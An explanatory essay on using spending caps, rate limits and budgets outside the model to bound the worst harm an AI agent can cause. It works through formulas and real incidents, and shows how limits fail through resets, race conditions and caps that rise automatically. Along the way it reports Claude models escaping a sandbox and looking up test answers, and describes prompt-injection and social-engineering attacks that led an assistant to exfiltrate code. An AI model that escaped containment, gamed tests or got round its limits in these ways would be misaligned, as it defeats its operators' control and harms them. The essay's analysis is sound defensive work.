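# Spending caps, rate limits and resource budgets as bounds on the worst harm an AI agent can do

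## Agents, their limits and the idea of a worst case

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with access to tools, which let it take actions such as paying an invoice, changing a database or sending an email. It continues until it finishes the task or something stops it. This uses money and computing power, so the people who run agents commonly set limits, such as a maximum number of dollars per day or requests per minute. Engineers have long used such limits to control costs and keep servers from overloading. Some AI developers now argue that they also limit the damage an agent can do, however the model inside it behaves.

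The claim matters more now that companies let AI act on live systems. According to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, businesses mostly used AI to look things up in 2025, but by 2026 they were deploying agents that change the settings of systems in daily use.

In one case from that report, a global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (a null marks an empty database field), the formatting tool it called failed, and the agent kept retrying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the case, and *One null value,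 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) goes through it in detail.

No single call was remarkable, but the agent made fifteen thousand in an hour, about four a second, at roughly $3 each. Churchill, who runs agents himself, thinks the company needed a hard limit, which stops the agent, and that most teams have only a soft limit, a dashboard that reports the spending afterwards. In his example, a hard limit stops the agent at call 200, which at the average price would have kept the bill under $700. Two hundred calls might still have disrupted some transactions, and budgets don't measure that kind of harm.

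### Agents, tool calls and credentials

Alexis (2026), in *Why AI agents go rogue*, cites IBM's definition of an agent as a system or program that autonomously performs tasks on behalf of a user or another system. An agent does this by running in a loop. A program sends an AI model a task, a list of tools and instructions for using them. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for its next reply. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the program cuts it off.

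The model doesn't access the ledger or the bank account directly. It writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out or refuses it. That software can check each request against a limit before acting on it. If the limit is 200 calls, a counter can refuse the 201st however good a reason the model gives, provided the agent cannot bypass the counter.

An agent also needs a credential, which proves to a system that a request comes from someone with the right to make it. Examples are a password and an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. "We are all handing agents cloud credentials right now," an engineer said in a discussion that InfoQ (2026) reported. A credential works for whoever holds it. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a theft from METR, a research organisation that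 evaluates AI models. A cap that the provider attaches to the key limits a thief as well as the agent, while a cap in the agent's own software doesn't limit the thief.

### How much, and what kind

A quantitative limit is any ceiling on how much an agent may use or do. The common ones differ in what they count.

| What the limit counts | An everyday example |
|---|---|
| Money | A travel-booking agent can pay at most $500 per trip |
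| Tokens, the pieces of text in which providers count and bill model use | A research assistant stops after two million tokens |
| Computing time | A data-analysis agent gets ten hours of rented processor time a month |
| Number of calls | A shopping agent can run 200 web searches per order |
| Actions per minute | An email agent can send five messages a minute |
| Running time | A coding agent shuts down after two hours, finished or not |
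| Agents at once | A company runs no more than ten agents side by side |

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can spend, and a resource budget limits the total tokens, time or calls in one run. Computing time can exceed running time when work happens in parallel, since ten processors working for an hour use ten hours of computing time. A rate limit caps the number of actions per minute but not the total, so an agent limited to five emails a minute can still send 7,200 a day.

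The number of agents running at once matters because agents can start other agents, and Google already anticipates "fleets" of them. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that a single prompt to OpenAI's coding agent Codex in July 2026 set off 826 parallel tasks, which used an estimated $78,000 in tokens with no spending cap in place. Cross is a secondary source and the sum is an estimate, so the case is weak evidence. If the numbers are about right, the average task cost under $100. A cap of $100 on each task might therefore have saved little, whereas a limit of ten tasks at a time would at least have slowed the spending enough for someone to notice.

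All of these limits settle how much. A permission settles what kind: which systems an agent can reach, and what it can do when it gets there. Security engineers have an old rule for permissions, called least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its job requires. Google Cloud recommends the same rule for agents. Anthropic, in *How we contain Claude across products*, gives the example of an agent that can read a database but not write to it, which a company can deploy far more broadly than an agent that can change live data. (Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models.)

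Permissions often allow more than they appear to. Pogorelec describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it a credential for an account they controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code to that account. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the permissions did not prevent this. A cap on the number of calls would probably not have helped either, since copying the code would take very few.

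The accounting agent had neither restricted permissions nor a budget. Churchill points out that its task required it to read the ledger and at most propose corrections, yet it could write directly to live financial systems. Read-only access without a budget would have protected the transactions, but the loop would still have cost about $50,000. A tight budget with write access would have kept the bill small but left the transactions at risk. Churchill calls the two restraints "the same instinct applied to two different resources", which is fair as advice to someone building an agent. But the difference matters when estimating the most harm an agent can do, because removing a permission eliminates a kind of harm, while a quantitative limit only reduces the amount.

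### The worst case and the expected case

Engineers call everything an agent could damage if it went wrong its blast radius. Anthropic uses the term in its account of risk, which it splits into the likelihood that an agent fails and the damage a failure could cause. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius has grown as models have become more capable and people have given them more access. A year before it published this account, Anthropic would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but such access is now routine there. In April 2026 the company held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

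The expected case is the sum of each outcome's damage multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent like the accounting one costs $2 on an ordinary run, and that one run in 10,000 falls into a $50,000 loop. The loops add an average of $5 to each run, for an expected cost of about $7. A finance department could accept that. But the figure depends heavily on the estimated rate of loops. If the true rate is one in 100, the expected cost is about $502 a run, and nobody learns this until the loops start.

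The worst case is the most harm possible under stated assumptions, however unlikely, so getting the failure rate wrong by a factor of 100 doesn't change it. It is easy to misjudge from past accidents. The loop in the Mandiant case had cost $50,000 by the time somebody caught it, but nothing in the design would have stopped it at that figure. At the same pace, a loop that began on a Friday evening and ran for 60 hours would have cost more than $3 million, unless something else ran out first.

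A worst case of $700 for an accounting agent with a cap of 200 calls assumes that the counter works, that no call costs much more than the average, and that the cloud bill is the only harm. Chuvakin (2025), in *AI agent security*, warns of agents that leak sensitive company data or cause a system outage, and neither of those harms appears on a cloud bill.

### Safety cases, and arguments that don't rest on the model

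A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators. A developer who writes one must set out the claim, the reasoning and the evidence, so critics can challenge each step. For an AI agent, the developer can base the safety case on the model's behaviour, arguing that the deployment is safe because they have tested the model thoroughly and it almost never does anything harmful.

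Safeguards on AI agents sometimes fail. Navrina Singh, who heads the AI governance company Credo AI, told Alexis that "we cannot assume an agent will behave as intended" merely because someone has given it instructions or it has passed an initial safety test. Anthropic's own figures support her point. A benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan measures prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who can make 100 attempts and adapt as they go succeed about 5 to 6% of the time. An automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they take effect and misses the rest. Human approval is not a reliable backstop either. Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests it put to them, and Anthropic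 found that people pay less attention to each request the more of them they see.

Developers also cannot just wait for better models. Anthropic observes that weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

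A safety argument based on the agent's surroundings requires no theory of the model's motives and no estimate of how often it will fail. Anthropic notes that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can extract it from there, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker. The evidence is also easier to produce, because testing whether a barrier holds is ordinary engineering. A developer who swaps in a new model can keep much of the old argument, but perhaps not all of it, since a more capable model may be able to do more harm with each dollar or each call. Barriers also fail. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into them, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

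The barriers Anthropic has in mind are access boundaries, which belong with permissions. The same reasoning applies to budgets and rate limits if an agent can do harm only by using things its operator counts, each counted unit can do only so much harm, and a hard limit outside the model's control stops the count at a known number. The damage then cannot exceed that number times the most harm one unit can do, whatever the model tries.

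## How a limit becomes a maximum-harm figure

Some security engineers assume that an attacker has already taken over the agent, then work out how much damage it can still do. Muruaga (2026) builds a scheme on that assumption in *Bounded Agents*. Each resource an agent might access gets a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent gets a budget that limits the total score it can accumulate. Software outside the model counts every action against that budget before carrying it out. An agent that delegates work to a helper passes on only its remaining budget, so an attacker who takes over the helper can do no more damage than that remainder and the helper's permissions allow.

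A score of 0.4 does not measure harm in money or lost records, though. To find the most harm a deployment can do, a developer has to estimate how much harm each action can do and count how many actions the limits allow.

### Multiplying and adding

The thing a limit counts is its metered unit, which might be a refund, an email, a call or a dollar. If the limit lets through at most N units in some period, and no single unit can do more than an amount h of harm, then the harm in that period is at most N × h. Most agents can act in more than one way, so the developer works out this product for each kind of action and adds the results:

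maximum harm = (N₁ × h₁) + (N₂ × h₂) + (N₃ × h₃) + …

Suppose an agent can send 100 emails and pay five invoices before anyone checks on it. If correcting a bad email costs at most $2 and an invoice can't exceed $200, the maximum-harm figure is 100 × $2 + 5 × $200 = $1,200.

The maximum-harm formula does not include a probability, whereas an expected-harm estimate depends on one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance that a run of n steps goes wrong as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that each step goes wrong. Even with p at one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of going wrong. According to the paper, estimates of p are poor because harmful actions are rare and attackers work to make old estimates wrong. The maximum-harm formula doesn't need p, but its N and h must be true maximums, while an expected-harm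 estimate can use averages.

N is often somewhat larger than the number in the settings. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) calculates the difference for a program that halts an agent after B unauthorised actions but checks the count only after every m actions. At the last check that doesn't trigger a halt, the count is at most B − 1. The agent can take at most m more actions before the next check, so the total can't exceed B + m − 1. With a limit of 25 and a check every ten actions, the agent can therefore take up to 34 unauthorised actions. The proof assumes nothing about the model and holds against any attacker.

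Token budgets can also run over because software learns how many tokens a model call used only when the call finishes, as Ye and Tan explain in *Agent Contracts* (2026). A budget can therefore block the next call but not the one in progress. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. For tokens, N is the budget plus the most tokens a single call can use. Payments are easier to limit because the request contains the amount, so the software can refuse it before any money moves.

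Developers sometimes expect a limit on the number of actions to limit the harm each action can do, or the reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists rate limits and budget caps among the layers that limit the damage any single action can do. But a rate limit lowers N, not h, so a single action can still do just as much damage. The opposite mistake is to put a ceiling on each action without limiting how many there can be. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) warns that an agent can take many actions, each under its ceiling, that together do far more damage than any one of them could.

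### Bursts and refills

When a limit sets a total for the whole run, N is that total. Under a rate limit, N grows with the time the agent runs. Many rate limiters also allow short bursts, which N has to include.

The common design for a rate limit is the token bucket, in which a "token" is a permit to act, not a piece of text that a model processes. Each agent has a bucket that starts full with b permits and refills at a steady rate r, never holding more than b. Each action takes one permit, and if none is left, the software refuses the action or makes it wait. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) gives the procedure in code. The software stores the number of permits left after the last request and the time of that request. When the next request comes, it adds r times the elapsed time to the stored number, up to the maximum b, and then decides whether to allow the action.

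The bound follows in a line. In any period of length T, an agent can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, and the permits that arrive during the period, which is at most r × T. So it can take at most

b + rT

actions. Wroclawski (1997), in *RFC 2211*, an internet standard for sharing out network capacity, states the same rule for data: "over all time periods, the amount of data sent does not exceed rT+b". The words "all time periods" matter here, because the bound holds from any starting moment, including the worst one.

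*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a bucket that holds four permits and gains one every three milliseconds, with a sender trying to send one packet every millisecond. The first five packets go through. When the sixth arrives, five milliseconds after the first, the bucket contains only two-thirds of a permit, so the packet has to wait or is lost. The formula gives 4 + 5/3, or 5.67, and since only whole packets can be sent, the limit over those five milliseconds is five packets.

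The chapter also describes senders that must satisfy two buckets at once, one for short peaks and one for the long-run average. Each bucket sets a maximum for a given period, and the sender can't exceed the smaller maximum. This applies to any set of limits on one kind of action, so a developer can calculate N under each limit and use the lowest.

### Limits that start afresh at midnight

Many spending caps use a fixed window, which means they add up the day's spending, block anything over the cap and return to zero at a fixed hour. Guan points out that a fixed window can let through double the limit when requests fall on both sides of the reset, and Apache APISIX's *rate limiting* guide describes the same flaw. If a cap of 100 calls a day resets at midnight, an agent can make 100 calls at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01, for a total of 200 calls in two minutes without exceeding the cap on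 either day.

Caps on real money work this way too. According to Stripe's documentation on spending controls for cards that businesses issue, a new card has a default limit of $500 a day, and all daily limits reset at midnight UTC. An agent with such a card could spend $1,000 within a few minutes, half just before the reset and half just after.

An agent under a daily cap can use the full cap once for each calendar day its run touches. The number of days touched is at most the length of the run in days, rounded up, plus one. A 12-hour run can touch two days, and a run from Friday evening to Monday morning touches four.

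Software can also reset a limit in the middle of a run. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies chains of agent steps in which a late failure can send the work back to an earlier step. Each step has a maximum number of attempts, and the steps that run again after such a repair get their attempts back. If the whole run allows R repairs, the total number of attempts can't exceed R + 1 times the sum of the steps' maximums. An operator can therefore calculate before the run that five steps with ten attempts each and two repairs will make at most 150 attempts. Daily caps follow the same rule, so an agent whose run crosses midnight once can use up to twice its daily cap.

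Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that if each step has its own repair allowance, the design most people would expect, two steps can send work back to each other forever without either counter reaching its limit. A limit that resets gives a maximum only if a second counter, which never resets, caps the number of resets.

A rolling window avoids the problem at midnight. At each request, the software counts the actions in the previous 24 hours, so no 24-hour period can contain more than the limit. However, it has to store the time of each action, which Guan estimates takes 800 megabytes for a million users with a limit of 100, compared with 16 megabytes for simple counters.

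Large services therefore estimate the number of recent requests. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes Cloudflare's method, which stores one count for the current minute and one for the previous minute, and assumes the previous minute's requests were spread evenly. In 400 million requests, only three sources exceeded their limit without being blocked, each by less than 15%. These measurements don't give the worst case, because a client that knows the method can exceed the limit by much more. Under a limit of 50 a minute, it can send 50 requests in the last second of one minute and nearly 50 more before the next minute ends. A shop that caps its own refunds has few enough of them to store every timestamp and count exactly.

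### A refund agent, worked through

An online shop might use an agent to read complaints and pay refunds. The agent can pay at most $200 per refund, and a token bucket with a burst of 10 and a refill of 20 an hour limits how many refunds it can pay. At 8 p.m. one day, someone finds wording that makes the agent grant every request and shares it with others. The staff come in at 8 a.m. the next day.

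In those 12 hours the agent can make 10 + 20 × 12 = 250 refunds. At $200 each, the shop can lose $50,000. The burst accounts for only $2,000 of that, and each hour adds $4,000. If somebody noticed and stopped the agent after three hours, the loss would be at most $14,000.

Now the shop adds a cap of $5,000 a day that resets at midnight. The night spans two calendar days, so the agent can pay at most $10,000. If the fault had run from eight in the morning to eight in the evening, the most would have been $5,000, but a maximum-harm figure has to use the worse case. The $10,000 is fifty refunds of $200, which the agent can pay in two hours if it starts at 11:15 p.m. with a full bucket. Under the cap, finding the fault after three hours might therefore prevent none of the loss.

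If the shop runs forty such agents, each with its own cap, the figure is forty times $10,000, or $400,000. If all forty share one cap, it is still $10,000.

| Limits in force | Most the shop can pay out in 12 unnoticed hours |
|---|---|
| One agent, rate limit only | $50,000 |
| One agent, $5,000 daily cap, all within one day | $5,000 |
| One agent, $5,000 daily cap, across midnight | $10,000 |
| Forty agents, rate limits only | $2,000,000 |
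| Forty agents, a $5,000 daily cap each, across midnight | $400,000 |
| Forty agents sharing one $5,000 daily cap, across midnight | $10,000 |

Rate limits add up in the same way as caps. For data flows that share a reservation, Wroclawski adds the refill rates together and the bursts together, so forty refund agents behave like one agent with a burst of 400 and a refill of 800 an hour. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that a network needs the full combined burst only when all the flows "gang up" at one instant. This is unlikely for unrelated traffic but much more likely for forty copies of one model that receive the same trick on the same evening. Those copies could pay out the whole $10,000 in the seconds around midnight.

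Ye and Tan's conservation law, the rule behind a shared cap, requires that the agents' total use never exceed the budget of the whole system. All eight popular agent-building frameworks they examined offered ceilings on iterations and running time, but none had this rule. Muruaga's inherited budgets would not supply it by themselves, because the proof covers a single chain of helpers, not forty agents working side by side. Ye and Tan's own test, fifty runs of a three-agent research team, found no violations, but it checked only that the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. One of those runs included the agent that used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. For the refund agents, the software has to check the shared total of money actually paid.

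Caps like these may do little to reduce losses on an average night. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulates a refund agent and reports a mean loss of $302 with no restriction and $287 under a fixed cap, about 5% less. This is compatible with the table, since a cap matters most in the rare run where nearly everything goes wrong. The simulation also counts a loss whenever the agent turns away a customer with a legitimate claim, and a cap on refunds doesn't limit those losses.

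### Five premises

The shop can write down $10,000 as its maximum-harm figure for the forty agents only if five things are true:

1. The limit holds.
2. The limit covers every route to the harm, and every agent.
3. Each metered unit does at most a known amount of harm.
4. Harms add up and do not multiply.
5. Exposure ends.

A cap can fail even when the code for it is running. Before each refund, the refund system reads the day's running total from a database, checks that there is room under the cap, pays the customer and writes the new total. Suppose the total is $4,800 and all forty agents request a $200 refund at the same moment. The software checks every request against the same $4,800 and approves all forty, so the shop has paid $12,800 under a cap of $5,000. Guan's rate limiter prevents this by reading, counting and recording in one step that no other request can interrupt. A declared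 limit may also have no code enforcing it, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found six such cases when they ran their checks on their own work.

The cap may also work as designed and miss most of the loss, because it covers only one route. Suppose the refund agent can also send out gift codes worth $200 each, which the cap doesn't count. At one a minute, it can send 720 in the 12 hours, adding $144,000 to the $10,000. Losses can also exceed the cap if the agent can start helpers with caps of their own, or begin a new session when the limits apply per session. Muruaga acknowledges that the scheme let through a test attack that read a confidential file in one session and sent it out in another. For unauthorised actions that the counter can't register, *Safety Does Not Compose* proves a limit only on their average number and on the odds of many more, and this depends on assumptions about probability.

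The refund agent's harm per unit can exceed $200, even though no refund can. Suppose the shop sells travel insurance, and refunding a premium cancels the policy. A customer who then breaks a leg abroad could face a hospital bill of almost any size. Some actions have no maximum harm at all. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems through which AI models can trade options, and found that 13 of them can reach an unbounded loss. A trader who sells the right to buy a share without owning one may have to buy one later at the market price, which can rise without limit. Limiting an agent to five such orders a day therefore doesn't cap the loss.

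Adding up harms assumes that the hundredth refund does no more damage than the first. The company that processes the shop's card payments might suspend its account once refunds pass a certain share of sales. Each refund before that point costs the shop $200, but the one that crosses it costs a week's takings. Different kinds of actions can also do more harm together than separately. Muruaga's example is an agent that may read confidential documents and send email outside the company. With both permissions it can leak the documents, which it couldn't do with only one. The refund agent has the same combination, because it reads customers' order histories and writes to customers.

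A developer could make the calculation valid by defining the harm per unit as the most that one further action could add, whatever the agent did before. For the refund agent that is a week's takings, so the maximum would be fifty times a week's takings, which is correct but too high to be useful. It is better to list the suspension as a separate harm that can happen once, though this only works if somebody has foreseen the suspension.

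The 12 hours in the example came from the shop's working day, and the software doesn't enforce them. Ye and Tan open their paper with two agents that sent each other requests for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000, before anyone noticed. Over eleven days, the refund agent could make 5,290 refunds totaling $1,058,000 under its rate limit alone. The daily cap would hold that to $60,000, since an eleven-day period can span twelve calendar dates. Over a year, even the capped system can pay out more than $1.8 million without breaking a limit.

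A total that never resets limits the loss however long a fault lasts. If the forty agents can pay out $20,000 between them before a person must approve more, the shop can lose at most $20,000 in refunds before that approval. The agents will also stop at $20,000 in a busy week when nothing is wrong, and customers will wait for their money until someone approves more. If that person doesn't check the refunds before approving, the total works like a cap that resets, and the possible loss again grows with the length of the fault.

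## Whether the limit holds

The shop's $10,000 figure depends on software refusing any refund that would break the cap. In practice, a so-called cap may be an email to the account's owner, a sentence in the agent's instructions or a number that the provider raises as spending grows. Even software that refuses transactions may act several minutes late, after spending has passed the cap by several hundred dollars.

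### Alerts, instructions and hard limits

A soft limit relies on a person to stop the spending, and that person may not respond in time. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, describes an alert that goes out at midnight on a Saturday, after which the spending continues until somebody reads it on Monday. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that a thief used a stolen key for Google's Gemini models to run up more than $82,000 in 48 hours, on an account that normally cost about $180 a month. Google Cloud's budget alerts could only notify the owner, not stop the spending.

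A ceiling written in the agent's prompt is weaker still. The model reads "Spend no more than $50" as part of its input, but nothing blocks a payment that brings the total to $51. The model might lose count or follow an attacker's instruction to ignore the ceiling. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of their own test tasks, in which an agent had to repair a ledger that didn't balance. The prompt forbade the agent to delete entries, but the automatic check tested only that debits equalled credits and that every entry had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, so deleting every entry was the easiest way to succeed, and only the prompt discouraged it.

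In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on agent safety, argues that safety rules have to sit outside the agent. People use agents because they find ways around problems that nobody planned for, and he thinks the same flexibility makes it very hard to guarantee anything by shaping how they reason. Careful prompting makes an agent succeed more often, but it can't establish that something will never happen. He would run the agent in an environment whose network settings block every connection except one to a gateway, a program that checks each tool call against fixed rules. If a shop's rules allow one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, the shop can work out the most it could refund without knowing what attackers will write.

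AWS sells such a gateway, but the argument depends on the rule the gateway enforces, not on the product. Brooker's sample rule allows a refund only if the amount is under $500, which limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. To allow only one refund per order, the gateway also needs an accurate record of earlier refunds before the next request arrives.

### Spending past the cap

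Spending records usually lag behind the spending itself, so a hard limit outside the agent can still let through more than its stated amount. The excess is called overshoot:

overshoot = (calls running at once × most one call can cost) + (spending rate × metering delay)

Suppose an agent can run up to 50 calls at once, each costing up to $2, and can start new calls worth up to $30 a minute. The meter runs ten minutes behind. When it reaches the cap, it does not yet include the calls that were running ten minutes earlier, which can cost 50 × $2 = $100, or the calls started since then, which can cost 10 × $30 = $300. Spending can therefore exceed the cap by up to $400.

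The formula does not include the cap, so the possible overspend is the same whatever the cap is. An extra $400 adds 4% to a $10,000 cap but raises a $20 cap to $420. Below a certain point, lowering the cap hardly helps, and the developer has to reduce the delay, the spending rate, the number of simultaneous calls or the cost of each call. A rate limit of 15 calls a minute at $2 each, with no burst, would guarantee that spending stays within the $30 a minute in the example. A spending cap with a slow meter therefore needs a rate limit as well.

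Google Cloud made its spend caps generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Each cap covers one service in one project and pauses new use of that service once the month's estimated cost passes the budget. Google Cloud acknowledges in *Manage spend cap budgets* that enforcement isn't instantaneous. It lets requests already in progress finish, bills the customer for any excess and suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The margin needed depends on how fast the customer's software can run up charges.

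When Google announced the caps in July, Nambi (2026) wrote in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services trigger within minutes, while billing data can take hours. To act that quickly, Google estimates costs from list prices without discounts, so the caps tend to stop spending early rather than late. For services without a quick estimate, the cap waits for the ordinary cost reports, which Google Cloud says can take more than 24 hours. At $30 a minute, a one-day delay adds $43,200 in spending.

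Customers can also cap their spending on Gemini models in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. VibeCodeHQ's *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps*, a secondary source, reports a delay of about ten minutes before the cap takes effect and warns that large batch jobs can exceed it in that time. According to a reply in *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a prepaid balance can also fall below zero because the system takes a few minutes to start blocking calls.

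AWS announced spend limits in September 2026, and Heaton quotes the company as saying it pauses a project "so your costs stay within" the limit. To guarantee that, AWS would have to pause the project early enough that any further charges still fit under the limit. In October, it was still offering the feature to only some customers.

### Deducting the cost in advance

Software can prevent overshoot through reservation, which means deducting the most a call could cost from the budget before the call starts. If that amount exceeds the remaining budget, the software refuses the call. Otherwise it runs the call and returns the unused amount to the budget.

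The most a model call can cost is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the maximum number of output tokens times the output price. The developer can count the input tokens before sending them and set the output maximum. Suppose, using invented prices, that input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15 per million. A call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 20,000 output tokens can then cost up to 60 cents, 30 for the input and 30 for the output. If the agent has only 50 cents left, the software can refuse the call or lower the output limit to about 13,000 tokens.

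Under reservation, the 50 simultaneous calls can't exceed the cap. If $60 remains and each call could cost up to $2, thirty calls start and the other twenty wait. Some calls may wait unnecessarily, though, because calls often cost much less than their maximum. If these calls usually cost 20 cents, the thirty will spend about $6 while $60 is reserved. Reservation also requires a known maximum cost for each call. A search service that charges for each record it finds may not provide one unless the request can limit the number of records.

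Microsoft's TokenOps makes this kind of check across a whole agent run. Each call passes through a small program that reads the run's total spending from a shared ledger and applies fixed rules. No AI model takes part in the decision, because "you don't want the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself." At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it already has. Before each call, it compares the call's maximum possible cost with the remaining budget, and shortens the output or halts the run if the call could exceed that budget. After halting a run, it refuses further calls until an operator resumes the run.

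Microsoft added the shared ledger after finding that two agents with separate counters could each spend an entire $2 budget. By default, though, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger only after each call, which saves time but lets agents in separate processes act on outdated totals. A stricter mode reads the ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. Even then, if two calls check the same remaining budget at once and neither reserves any of it, both can go ahead. The ledger does record calls in progress, but Microsoft doesn't say whether their maximum possible cost counts against the budget.

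Microsoft ran 27 trials on two agent systems, browser-use and MetaGPT. With TokenOps, the average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. This is good evidence that TokenOps saves money, but the maximum harm depends on the most expensive run, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the remaining run overspent or failed to finish. Even 27 successes out of 27 would have been compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

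### Ceilings that rise by themselves

In April 2026 an attacker charged more than 60,000 requests overnight to the Google Cloud account of Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia who had set a budget of A$10 (about US$7). The bill came to A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. The attacker had found the public address of a small service that Davies had published months before. Google's own software signed each request with the key stored inside the service, so the attacker never needed to steal it.

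The A$10 budget was only an alert. By the time Davies saw it, Google had charged A$10,000 to his card, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to its support staff. The account also had a hard ceiling of $2,000 a month, set by his usage tier. When spending passed $1,000 during the attack, Google's system moved the account up a tier, which raised the ceiling to between $20,000 and $100,000.

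Google publishes the rules for these tiers.

| Tier | What an account needs to enter it | Monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A linked billing account | $250 |
| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

A Gemini API account can move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 after paying $100, well short of its $250 ceiling, and from Tier 2 to Tier 3 after paying $1,000, half of its $2,000 ceiling. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes these upgrades as automatic and immediate. If the account is more than 30 days old and Google collects payment as the spending happens, neither ceiling is likely to stop an attacker. A worst-case estimate for such an account should therefore use the Tier 3 ceiling, for which Google gives no fixed maximum.

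Rod Danan, who runs a company that helps people prepare for job interviews, normally paid Google less than $50 a month. According to Johnson (2026), in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, Google charged him $3,000 and then another $5,000 five minutes later, and the total had reached $10,138 by the time he shut the service down. If the charges kept pace with the usage, it was costing him about $1,000 a minute. At that rate, even a working cap could have let through $10,000 if its meter ran ten minutes behind. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a customer whose family runs a tyre shop in Brazil writes that the amount at which Google billed the account rose from R$2,000 to R$20,000 in 31 minutes on 10 June.

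Google told Johnson that the problem was industry-wide and mostly due to customers leaking their keys, and recommended that customers audit their keys and keep them out of public code. That explanation is incomplete, because for years Google had told customers to put the keys for its Maps service on public web pages, and researchers at Truffle Security found that the same keys could later give access to Gemini. Google eventually refunded both customers Johnson named, and Davies's charge also appears to have been waived. But Google said it would keep raising spending limits automatically, and a copy of its billing page from 26 June, published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), still describes accounts moving up the tiers with spending and age.

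Customers now have more ways to limit their own spending. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* explains that the tier ceiling is separate from the caps customers set for their projects. By June, Google had also added rate limits based on spending, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), and the Google Cloud caps followed. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* reports that Google had raised caps that users set themselves, which conflicts with Google's account. The confusion may come from the tier ceilings, since one of Johnson's sources expected his bill to stop at $250, the Tier 1 ceiling.

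Raising limits automatically can prevent outages for legitimate customers. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a customer complains that the $250 ceiling failed to rise after nearly $2,000 of legitimate spending, which cut off an application that people were using. Google's rule treats higher spending as a sign of a good customer, but it counts a thief's spending the same way. If a person had to approve each increase, attackers could no longer raise the ceiling just by spending, but some honest customers would have to wait.

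A cap can also stop limiting spending after it has triggered. In July, Nambi wrote that a triggered Google Cloud cap would block usage until someone lifted it. The cap now lifts itself on the first day of the next month and starts again from zero, so it has the same weakness as a daily cap that resets at midnight. If somebody lifts it by hand to get a service running again, the service has no cap for the rest of the month unless they also raise the amount. Anyone calculating the maximum harm therefore has to use the highest level a limit can reach without a deliberate decision, and assume that nobody lifts the cap in a hurry.

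### A ceiling inside each attempt

A limit can also fail within a single run. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed a system in which an agent attempts a task, a separate program checks the result, and a file written in advance sets the limits, including a ceiling on running time. Many systems check such a ceiling only between attempts, so one long attempt can run far past it. Their software calculates the remaining time just before each attempt and stops the agent when that time runs out.

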